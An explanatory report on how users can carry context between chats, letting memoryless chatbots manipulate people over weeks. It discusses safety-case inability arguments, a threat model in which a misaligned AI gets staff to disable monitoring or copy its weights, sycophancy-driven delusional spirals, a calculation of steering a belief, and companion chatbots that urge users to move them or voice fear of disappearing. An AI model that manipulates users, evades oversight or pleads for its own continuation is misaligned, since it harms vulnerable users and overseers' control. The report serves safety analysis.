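# How human users can supply the continuity in AI manipulation across many conversations

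## The safety argument from forgetting, and the reply to it

Chatbots that run on large language models normally start each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Manipulation often takes time. A con artist, for example, may spend weeks winning a victim's trust before asking for money. Some people argue that an AI system could not do the same, because it forgets each conversation and plans poorly over long periods. The reply is that the user remembers earlier conversations and can supply the continuity that the system lacks.

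Manipulation is influencing a person, the target, by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them good reasons. Target-carried continuity is the linking of separate conversations by what the target remembers, chooses to return to and raises again, rather than by anything the model stores.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

Developers use arguments like the one from forgetting in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already used the method, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) worked out how developers could apply it to advanced AI. In this version, the developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%.

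They sorted the possible arguments into four groups. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that monitoring and restrictions would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even though it could do otherwise, and a deference argument relies on the judgment of a credible AI adviser. They illustrated inability with a would-be diamond thief who is an infant and cannot walk, so the door doesn't need a lock.

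To show that a system is unable to cause a harm, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) first lists strategies by which the system or its users could bring it about. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real strategies. Ordinary prompting may not bring out everything the system can do, so it must still fail after developers have trained it further on human demonstrations of the tasks. The developer must also show that this training would have exposed the ability, that the system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system itself.

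Clymer and colleagues expected red teams to miss some strategies, so they wanted a margin of safety between what a system can do and what would be dangerous. They suggested that a developer could answer the worry that a system might devise its own strategies by testing how well it plans. In an inability argument, poor planning is therefore a reason to think both that the system would fail at a known strategy and that it will not come up with an unknown one, but it offers no protection against a harmful process that needs no plan.

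Their definitions also bear on forgetting, because the deployment setting can include interactions with users. An inability argument about manipulation therefore has to cover what happens when the system interacts with people who have memories and habits, and testing the model in isolation covers only part of that.

### The same argument applied to manipulation

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) adapts this framework to manipulation. It considers the threat from a misaligned system, one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, working inside the company that built it. Such a system might get employees to widen its access, switch off monitoring or copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server. Some attacks are simple, such as a bribe, while others run over many interactions. In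 one scenario, a system doing safety research earns credibility through useful contributions, presents its requests for more access as a way to speed up the work, and points to its track record when a researcher hesitates. The paper defines manipulation broadly, to include bribery, threats and even sound argument as well as deception.

They divide inability arguments into direct and indirect ones. A direct argument rests on realistic tests in which the model fails to manipulate people more often than a threshold set in advance, even though evaluators encourage it as strongly as they can and the scenarios are close to the real deployment. To be realistic, these tests need human participants. They say researchers had run many studies of AI manipulation in simple settings, but nobody had yet tested a model that manipulates people towards a misaligned goal such as disabling oversight.

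An indirect argument works from a missing skill. If the harm requires some ability and the model does not have it, the attempt would fail. Dassanayake and colleagues give an initial list of such abilities:

- situational awareness, which is the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, down to such details as which employees hold which privileges;
- strategic planning, which covers forming a plan and adapting it after setbacks;
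- theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings to other people and to predict what they will do.

Under strategic planning, they count "failure to maintain strategies over extended interactions" as evidence of inability. The argument from forgetting relies on an extreme case of this failure, in which the model loses its plan when the user closes the chat.

Dassanayake and colleagues qualify their list in ways that weaken any such use of it. They rate indirect arguments below direct ones, because an indirect argument must also assume that the list covers every mechanism by which the model could succeed. They allow that strength in one skill may make up for weakness in another. For example, a model with a sophisticated theory of mind but limited planning might still manipulate effectively in short interactions. They also include in strategic planning the ability to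 pursue a strategy "statelessly", across separate instances and interactions. Copies of a model that share no record could still influence users in the same direction if each would make the same choice in the same circumstances. Even on their account, then, manipulation does not strictly require the model to have its own memory.

### What a model keeps between conversations

When a user sends a message, software gives the language model the whole thread so far, along with standing instructions from the company, and the model generates its reply from that text. The exchange does not change the model's weights, which were set in training. Within a single thread, the model can read back as far as its context window allows, which is the largest amount of text it can take in at once, so a very long conversation may have a good deal of continuity of its own. Once the thread outgrows the window,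 the software has to cut or summarise the older part.

A new conversation starts empty because the software begins a new text without the earlier one. The old thread usually still exists in the user's chat history, but the model does not receive its contents unless something adds them to the new conversation. The user can do this by pasting in an old exchange or retelling it.

The company can also supply continuity through product memory, a feature that stores material from past conversations and feeds it to the model in new ones. *PersistBench* (2026) is a set of tests for assistants with this feature. It covers cases in which stored facts about the user come up where they don't belong or make the model more inclined to agree. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), developers add such memory for continuity and personalisation. The paper recommends, as the safest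 default, that a system keep little and let people review and revoke what it keeps.

Stored text does not amount to a plan. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that chatbots lack a persistent state that joins memory, goals and role over time, and that adding more unstructured memory does not create one. It attributes this partly to training from human ratings, which rewards replies that look good now and does not build goals that last from turn to turn. It cites failures at several products, including the companion app Character.AI and an Air Canada customer-service bot. The paper treats the missing state as a defect that can cause harm, because engagement and fluency can then override safety priorities in the moment, whereas the argument from forgetting treats it as a protection.

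### The argument in premises, and the reply

Set out in full, the argument from forgetting runs as follows.

1. To manipulate a person over weeks, a system needs continuity: later conversations have to build on earlier ones.
2. That continuity has to come from the model.
3. The model lacks it, because each conversation starts without a record of the last and because the model is poor at keeping to one aim through a long series of steps.
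4. Therefore the model cannot manipulate a person over weeks.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise is close to a definition of a campaign, though a single conversation can do damage without one. The claim that continuity has to come from the model is easy to overlook, because human manipulators nearly always keep track themselves. A confidence trickster, for example, remembers what he told the victim last week and decides when to call.

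The reply denies that claim. Suppose a man asks a chatbot on Monday about a quarrel with his sister, and comes away with the idea that she is jealous of him. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks how to deal with a jealous sister. The model has no record of Monday's conversation, but the new one picks up where it ended because he remembered the idea, decided to come back, and put it in his first message. That message gives the model the information it would otherwise have needed to store.

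This is an objection to the safety argument, and it does not show that any model has manipulated anyone over weeks. The man brought back a belief about his sister, but not any plan the model may have had. The objection leaves open whether a campaign of manipulation needs such a plan.

One has to assemble the reply from several works, and Dassanayake and colleagues provide most of the material. Their concession about short interactions becomes much larger if a person can join short interactions into a long one, and target-carried continuity may be the kind of mechanism that a list of model skills could leave out. Their scenarios depend on it in places. The employee carries the trust that builds over many interactions, and an appeal to a track record works only on somebody who remembers the record or can look it up. Other parts of the same scenarios need the system to keep a record, such as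 the psychological profile it builds from past exchanges.

Work on product memory tends to treat the machine as the source of continuity. *GRAVITY* (2026), which presents a method for improving the long-term memory of conversational agents, warns that better memory could make manipulation more convincing, because an agent could exploit personal knowledge gathered over time. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) gives a similar warning about long-term profiles and targeted manipulation. Both warnings are plausible, but neither conflicts with the reply, because a model's memory could help a manipulator without being the only source of continuity.

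### Whether the model still lacks continuity

The claim that the model lacks continuity is partly about memory and partly about planning. The part about memory holds for a plain chat thread but fails, at least to some extent, wherever a company has switched on product memory.

The best-known evidence on planning comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines using the time people take to complete tasks. METR times skilled professionals on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each model's results to predict how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

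When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Dassanayake and colleagues cited that paper a few months later as evidence that frontier models struggle with long-term planning. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a higher figure from The Information, of about a human work week. The exact number is uncertain because METR estimated, rather than measured, most of the human times for the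 longest tasks. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

Progress is slower where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was borderline on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below the standard.

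Results from real work are also lower. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that the horizon for an 80% success rate was about nine minutes using Google's internal data and sixteen using OpenAI's. Changing a person's beliefs over weeks looks more like these messy tasks than like a programming problem with an answer key. It is therefore still plausible to assume that AI would plan long influence campaigns poorly, but the measurements behind that assumption come from other kinds of work, and the figures from early 2025 are badly out of date.

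### Hours of work and weeks of calendar time

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, using the time a human expert needs, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time a model can go on acting. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not show that a model cannot keep up a campaign for three weeks.

Someone who chats for twenty minutes a day over three weeks talks for seven hours in total, across 504 hours of calendar time. Seven hours is well within a 27-hour time horizon, but that does not show that a model could run the campaign. In METR's tests, an agent works through each task in one run, without losing its record each night. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also quotes METR's admission that none of the tasks in its 2025 paper involved interaction with other agents and that very few penalized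 mistakes. In a manipulation campaign, the model has to deal with a person, who may take offence after a few days and stop talking to it.

The comparison can also make a campaign look harder than it is. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand different people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A three-week influence campaign could be either kind of task, depending on who keeps track of the earlier conversations. If the model has to remember them, the campaign is a single seven-hour task with twenty gaps. But if the target supplies that knowledge at the start of each conversation, the model faces a twenty-minute task twenty-one times.

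METR compares the people who could do its tasks in the stated time to new hires and freelancers, who start with little context. A model at the start of a new thread is in much the same position, and a target who retells the story so far briefs it as a client would brief a new freelancer. A short time horizon then gives little reassurance, because the model only has to stay coherent for one day's conversation. The conversations still have to happen in order, though, and each can build only on what the person kept from the one before.

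## How a system without memory can move a person step by step

Continuity does at least five jobs in a long campaign of manipulation:

- storing what earlier conversations established, such as facts about the target and claims the target has accepted;
- starting the next contact;
- choosing the subject, so that a new conversation takes up an old theme;
- accumulating the change, so that each shift in belief adds to the ones before it;
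- keeping the direction, so that the shifts point the same way.

A lone confidence trickster does nearly all of these jobs himself, but criminal organisations split them up. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams. In these scams, workers build an emotional relationship with a target by text message and then push the target into a fake investment. Low-level workers, many of them victims of trafficking, make the first contact and collect the target's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. They use scripts to keep up the relationship for weeks or months, then hand the target over to senior staff, who take the money. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on the stages before the handover.

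| Job | Who does it in a romance-baiting scam | Could the target do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing what was established | Workers, who pass key facts to their team, and the victim | Yes, by remembering and retelling it |
| Starting the next contact | Workers, who send frequent messages | Yes, by opening a new chat |
| Choosing the subject | Workers, using scripts | Yes, by raising it again |
| Accumulating the change | The victim | Yes, and nobody else can |
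| Keeping the direction | Managers and their playbook | Only in part |

The change in belief accumulates in the target even when criminals do everything else. It is harder for a target to supply the direction. Someone who keeps bringing up the same suspicion gives her conversations a direction, but it is her own. If her belief grows without the model favouring any end, the result is drift. Steering means moving a person towards an end that the model's own goals or dispositions favour, so something in the model must push the same way each time. A fixed habit could do this without a record of earlier conversations.

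### Why a record of the past can be unnecessary

Research on sequential decisions gives a formal reason to doubt that a manipulator needs memory. In a Markov decision process, a decision-maker observes a system and picks an action. She receives a payoff, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on its current state and the action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and a memoryless policy uses only what the decision-maker can observe now. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) restates the standard result that if the number of states and actions is finite and the decision-maker can see the state, some memoryless policy does as well as any policy with memory.

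This follows from the definition of a state, which contains everything about the past that affects the future. Two histories that end in the same state therefore lead to the same possible futures with the same probabilities, and the best action after one is also the best action after the other. For example, someone who takes over a chess game halfway through needs to know only the position and a few facts that the board does not show, such as whether the king has moved.

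In a campaign of manipulation, the state is the person's beliefs, and each conversation is one step. "Memoryless" here means only that the model has no record of earlier conversations; it can still read the current one. If what the person does next depends only on her beliefs, and she reveals them by talking, a model with a complete archive of her chats has no advantage over a model without one. The man with the jealous sister, for example, revealed his belief in his opening message on Thursday.

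Researchers had already modelled people similarly in work on recommender systems, which learn what articles or videos to show. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) treats the user's preferences as something the system's choices can change. It defines a system as exploiting this if, in at least one state, the system chooses differently than it would have learned to in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. Researchers can apply that test to choices in particular states without finding a stored plan.

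The theorem shows that a good memoryless policy exists, but not that a language model follows one. Finding the policy may take a lot of foresight, because the best action now depends on what it makes possible later. But that planning can be done when the policy is made, for example during training, so whoever carries out the policy doesn't need to plan ahead. In some settings a persuader loses nothing by being short-sighted. Renault, Solan and Vieille studied an adviser who commits to a rule for releasing information, round by round, to someone choosing between a risky and a safe action. A greedy adviser maximizes the current round's payoff while disclosing as little as possible. They proved that this strategy is optimal in many cases, but not all.

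### When the model sees only part of the state

People do not reveal all their beliefs when they open a chat. When the decision-maker gets only partial or unreliable information about the state, the process is a partially observable Markov decision process, and the guarantee does not hold.

Singh and colleagues showed how badly a fixed rule without memory can fail, using an example with two actions and two states that look identical. In each state, the right action earns R and moves the system to the other state, where that same action is wrong. The wrong action loses R and leaves the system where it is. A decision-maker who can tell the states apart switches actions every time and always earns R. One who cannot, and who follows a fixed rule without memory, has to repeat the same action forever, so she earns R at most once and then loses R at every step.

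Suppose R is 10 and each payoff counts for 90% as much as the one before it. A system that sees the state earns 100 in total, while the best fixed action earns −80. Tossing a coin at every step earns zero on average. Alternating between the two actions earns at least 80 and requires remembering only the last action. The gap between seeing the state and using the best fixed action grows in proportion to R, so the loss has no upper limit.

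A persuader has the same difficulty when two people open a chat with the same words but need different replies. The man with the jealous sister may have already tried Monday's advice and found it made the quarrel worse. If he doesn't mention this, a model without a record may repeat the advice, and he may stop trusting the model.

Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, cite a maze that Littman described in 1994, where the best memoryless policy can again be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. Kaelbling (1996) discusses an agent that, without memory or random choices, takes an infinite number of steps on average to reach a printer.

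Littman also proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. This difficulty is no reason to expect the policy to work badly once found. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) points out that finding the best policy with memory is even harder.

Loch and Singh (1998) objected in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* that these were worst cases. They tested a standard learning method on problems from earlier papers, including a small grid in which the agent sees only the eight squares around it. Many places look alike, so the agent has only 30 distinct views. Even so, the best memoryless policy took a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that always knows where it is.

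They got a different result on a grid with 11 squares, where the agent could usually tell only whether there was a wall on its left or right. The best memoryless policy earned an average of 0.024 per step. When the agent could also use its previous observation, the average rose to 0.1124, close to the 0.12 achieved by the best method with a fuller memory. Cohen and Parmentier later ran a much larger comparison on a public library of test problems. In 60% of the problems, the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the best policy with memory.

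None of these problems involves persuasion, so the percentages do not apply to chatbots. But the results suggest that how much worse a system does without memory depends on what the current observation leaves out, and that a little information about the past can make up most of the difference. A user who begins with "I tried what you suggested and she got angry" gives the model this kind of information.

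### Keeping the record outside the system

An agent without memory can also store information outside itself. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave learning agents extra actions that set or clear bits in an external memory, and included those bits in what the agent observes. In one problem, a cart has to drive to a loading point and back to an unloading point, but it cannot sense whether it is carrying anything, so halfway along the track it cannot tell which way to go. A single external bit, which the cart changes at each end, solves the problem. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the agent and its external memory behave optimally as a whole. Target-carried continuity works in much the same way, with the person's memory as the store.

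The agent does not have to create such a record on purpose. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each agent chose its moves from its current view alone. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible shortest path did better than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. In another version, the agent's own movements left a trail that slowly faded. The trail reduced the capacity an agent needed, although the effect was statistically significant for only one agent size. The researchers rewarded the agents for reaching the goal, not for leaving or following trails.

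Martin and colleagues also proved a theorem about artifacts, which they define as observations that guarantee some earlier observation. A folded page corner, for example, shows that the reader must have seen the page unfolded before. If a history contains an artifact, one can remove at least one observation from it without losing any information about what comes next. A remark in a chat rarely establishes an earlier event with that certainty. The man with the jealous sister may have got the idea from a chatbot or from his wife. Martin and colleagues leave such cases of partial information to future work.

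People also store information less reliably than a bit or a painted trail does. They forget things, reword them and hear other opinions between conversations, and the model cannot control exactly what they retain. The formal results therefore support the reply only to the extent that people bring the relevant information back to later conversations.

### A chatbot with no record and no goal

Most of these results concern agents that pursue a payoff over time. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) instead models a chatbot that tries only to validate what the user has just said. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user regardless of the truth. Chandra and colleagues wanted to explain delusional spirals, in which a user grows more confident of a false belief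 as the chatbot affirms it over a series of exchanges.

The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian. She changes her beliefs by exactly the amount that probability theory prescribes, given her assumptions about the chatbot. She is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
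2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence, such as that day's headlines about vaccines.
3. The bot picks a fact to report. An impartial bot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round starts from there.

In the simulations, vaccines are safe, and the user starts out 50% confident that they are. Each piece of evidence is weak, pointing towards "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran 10,000 simulations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a run as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident at any point that vaccines are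 dangerous.

Naive users, who assume the bot is impartial, almost never became deluded when it was impartial. The rate of delusion was significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it kept rising with the level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became deluded. The other half became confident of the truth only by luck, because the bot's replies no longer carried any information about vaccines.

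Restricting the bot to true facts lowered the rate but did not remove the effect, because the bot can still choose between two facts. When a user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial bot gives her a supporting fact 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic bot can give her one whenever at least one of the two facts supports her claim, which happens 64% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often. She was much safer. When the bot could invent facts, her risk was significantly above the impartial baseline only if 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, she tended to notice the pattern and discount what the bot said. A bot limited to true facts was more dangerous to her, probably because selective truth leaves fewer signs of bias. With that bot, her risk was significantly above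 the baseline once 20% of replies were sycophantic.

The bot keeps no record and chooses each reply using only the opinion in the latest message and that round's evidence. Chandra and colleagues stress that it isn't trying to convince the user of either answer, and that any confident belief emerges from the interaction without a plan. Only the user's belief passes from one round to the next, so spreading the 100 rounds over 100 separate chats would give the same results, as long as the user came back each time with her belief intact.

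In the paper's model, the opinion that the user first expresses tilts the direction of the fully sycophantic spiral but does not determine it, although the paper attributes the direction to that opinion. The user draws a new opinion in every round, and after one validating reply she is only 60% confident, so she may well say the opposite next time. The model's probabilities imply that about 74% of naive users end up on the side they first mentioned and the rest on the other.

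The process is drift, because the bot does not favour either answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a related result about a chatbot that generates examples as if the user's hypothesis were true. Each user picks a hypothesis according to her beliefs, so across many users the examples turn up exactly as often as those users expected. The average belief therefore does not change, while individual users become more certain of whichever hypothesis they happened to start with.

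They then tested the idea on 557 people, who tried to guess a rule about sets of three numbers while a chatbot supplied examples over three rounds. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% of participants found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. With random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The task took about five minutes, so the experiment supports the mechanism within a single sitting but doesn't show what people would have believed a week later.

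### How much the target has to retain

The following calculation is original to this report and extends the model by Chandra and colleagues in two ways. First, it replaces the sycophant with a bot that always favours one answer, whatever the user says, so the user is steered rather than drifting. The bot still works without memory because it follows the same rule every time. Second, the bot sends only one message per conversation, so the user has to supply all the continuity. The calculation does not address how a real model might acquire such a disposition.

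The user's belief is easiest to follow as odds, the probability that the favoured answer is true divided by the probability that it is false. A naive user treats each message as honest evidence, which would have a likelihood of 3/5 if the favoured answer is true and 2/5 if it is false, so each message multiplies her odds by 1.5. She starts at even odds, or 50%, and reaches 60% after one conversation, 84% after four and 96% after eight. She first passes 99% after twelve.

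This assumes that she forgets nothing. Suppose instead that between conversations she keeps only a fraction r of her log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are zero at 50%, so partial forgetting moves her back towards being undecided. Each conversation adds ln(1.5), or about 0.405, and each gap multiplies the total by r. After n conversations her log-odds are

ln(1.5) × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

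As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of ln(1.5)/(1 − r). At the ceiling, she loses as much in each gap as she gains in each conversation, so further conversations add nothing overall. A belief of 99% corresponds to log-odds of ln(99), or about 4.595. The ceiling is above that only if r is greater than about 0.91.

Longer conversations lower the threshold for r. With four messages in each, the ceiling is four times as high on the log-odds scale, and r has to exceed only about 0.65.

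| Fraction kept between conversations (r) | Highest belief, one message each | Conversations to reach 99% | Highest belief, four messages each | Conversations to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No ceiling | 12 | No ceiling | 3 |
| 0.95 | Over 99.9% | 17 | Over 99.9% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 98.3% | Never | Over 99.9% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 88.4% | Never | Over 99.9% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 79.4% | Never | 99.6% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | Never | 96.2% | Never |

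Real conversations are often longer than this. In the logs of 19 chatbot users analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the median conversation had 14 messages. If the chatbot wrote half of them and each of its messages multiplied the odds by 1.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.38. But later messages in a chat tend to repeat earlier ones, so a sensible user would not count each as new evidence. Chandra and colleagues also chose their likelihoods arbitrarily. If each message multiplied the odds by only 1.1, the threshold would be about 0.98 for one message per conversation and 0.92 for four.

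The figures in the table are for the end of a conversation, when the belief is strongest. The belief will have weakened somewhat if the person acts on it later. If it has to be at 99% just before the next conversation starts, the thresholds rise to about 0.92 for one message and 0.74 for four.

The value of r also depends on how often she comes back, because it measures how much survives the gap between conversations. Suppose she keeps 98% of her log-odds from one day to the next. If she returns every four days, she keeps 92% between conversations, which is enough to reach 99% with single messages. If she returns once a week, she keeps 87% and never gets beyond about 96%.

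The example's most generous assumption is that the user never becomes suspicious. An impartial source would rarely send twelve messages in a row favouring the same answer. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the bot always gives the same answer whatever the facts. If she remembers all twelve messages and reasons perfectly, that suspicion rises to about 90%, and her belief in the favoured answer falls back to about 55%. Memory can therefore protect the target as well as help the manipulator. The danger is greatest for someone who remembers her conclusion but forgets that she heard only one side.

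Whether a model without memory could move a person this far therefore depends on r, how much of a change in belief people keep until the next conversation. This is an empirical question that a model of the chatbot can't answer, and some studies of chat logs can't either. For example, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how chatbots and users reinforce each other's delusions, but it resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it can't estimate r.

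## What people remember and carry into the next conversation

Besides a changed belief, a person can bring facts, old messages and descriptions of how the chatbot used to behave into a new chat. Much of the evidence comes from people who treat a chatbot as a companion, because they have a strong reason to want each conversation to continue the last one. They are not typical users, but they show how a determined person can make up for a model's lack of memory.

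### Ways of restoring context

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. One member says that retelling the past isn't wasted effort, because it strengthens intimacy, and recommends keeping logs or PDFs of important conversations. Another suggests asking the chatbot to describe its own style and saving the description in the custom instructions, which the user writes once and the software adds to every new chat.

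| What the person does | What the model receives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Retells the past from memory | A short account in the person's own words | The original wording, most of the detail, and often who first suggested an idea |
| Pastes in old text | The exact words of the chosen passages | Whatever the person left out, including doubts and objections |
| Writes standing instructions | A description of how to behave, in every chat | The events and reasons behind the description |
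| Checks that the chatbot is "the same one" | A greeting or test question, then the person's reaction to the reply | Nearly everything, since the model has no record to compare it with |

The model cannot verify what users report from earlier conversations. If the man with the jealous sister writes "you told me she was jealous" in a new thread, the model cannot tell whether an earlier chat contained that statement, only a suggestion that she might be, or no mention of her. Pasted text is more exact than memory, but the user chooses the passages and can edit them.

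Testing whether a chatbot is the same one as before proves little, because a fluent reply in the right style will pass whether or not anything connects the two conversations. A failed test can still restore some continuity, because each correction the user makes gives the model more information about the character they expect. One member of the Reddit community tells others to say so when the chatbot drifts out of character and to praise it when it gets the tone right.

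Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied the same community through 41,867 posts and comments, and added 43 survey responses and 13 interviews with people who had AI companions. Interviewees kept long "memory documents" about themselves and their companions, some in Google Docs or Obsidian. They had to prune these regularly because the chatbot could take in only a limited amount of text. Most also used "anchor words", phrases they repeated to bring back a familiar manner after an update. Lee and colleagues suggest that such phrases tie the personality to a stable representation inside the model. Their study did not test this, and a simpler explanation is that a model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given.

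Some of the chatbots asked for these documents, wrote them or did most of the work of organising them. The person then carries words the model wrote, which is closer to the external memory in the experiments by Peshkin and colleagues, where the agent itself set the bits. A model with a fixed tendency can also affect later conversations this way. If it tends to describe itself as the only one who understands the user, that description can end up in the document and so in every chat that starts from it.

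Standing instructions are a borderline case of target-carried continuity. The person decides what they contain, but the company's software stores and delivers them, so she no longer has to remember them.

### Rituals in the chat logs of harmed users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, published in March 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports such users. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. That left 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

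The team drew up 28 codes, which are labels for things a message might contain, such as romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, applied them to all the messages. To check its work, three researchers judged each of 560 messages. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. Most of the model's errors were false alarms. It found a match in 299 of the 560 messages, and the human majority rejected 116 of those matches.

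Moore and colleagues' most relevant finding here comes from reading the transcripts rather than from their coding of them. Participants devised elaborate rituals and coded messages to protect and pass on the memory of "their" chatbot, and to check between sessions that it was still theirs. One participant asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into multiple conversations, revising it along the way. In its replies, the chatbot credited the message with causing "emergent behavior". Another participant invented a greeting to test whether the chatbot was the same one, and their exchanges became increasingly ritualised.

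The pasted message is a nearly complete example of continuity carried by the target. The model wrote it, but the user kept it, decided when to use it and improved it between conversations. The user had asked for the message, and nothing in the case summary suggests that the model was pursuing an aim of its own.

The study does not show how common this is. Moore and colleagues did not count how often people carried context from one conversation to another, and none of the 28 codes records it. They list rituals as a theme in six of the 19 logs, but the theme also includes rituals other than carrying context. Five participants supplied only one conversation each, so their logs could not show a link between conversations. Product memory may also have supplied some of the continuity. The researchers left out messages that ChatGPT's export marks as hidden, which can include background text that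 the model received but the user never saw.

Long threads also provided continuity, leaving people less to carry into the next conversation. Conversations averaged about 82 messages, but the median was 14 and the longest had 5,067.

When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These figures measure how long people stayed in one conversation, not whether they came back to start another. They are also correlations, and someone already absorbed in the relationship is likely both to send romantic messages and to have long conversations.

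The participants were a self-selected group who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and one of them accounts for 31% of the messages. Their logs show that some people deliberately carry context over, but can't be used to estimate how common this is among ordinary users. The same limit applies to *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which fitted its statistical model to nearly the same logs.

### Personas that users keep as text

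Some users keep a text solely to bring back a chatbot persona in a new chat. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay from September 2025, Lopez describes personas that users say they have "awakened", many of which share a set of mystical themes. She calls the saved texts "spores", and each contains the information that defines one persona. Users share guides to making spores, detailed enough for people with no technical background. Most keep their spores for themselves, but a few spread them widely.

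Lopez distinguishes these from "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a persona of this general kind in anyone's chat. She tried a few, and about half worked, even on a version of ChatGPT that these communities considered less prone to such behaviour. A short text can therefore bring out a similar character in a model that has no history with the user.

She found it fairly common for users to move a persona to another company's model, and often the idea seemed to come from the AI. Many participants in Lee and colleagues' interviews also said that their companion had encouraged a move away from ChatGPT, and a few said it had expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. A model can produce such an appeal without any record of earlier chats. If each new chat begins with a text about a living being under threat, a request for rescue is a natural continuation.

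Old conversations can also affect models that had no part in them. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and uses them to test other chatbots. Current chatbots still showed behaviours typical of such spirals. However, the test presents each history as a conversation already under way, which may affect a model more strongly than an old log that a user pastes into a single message.

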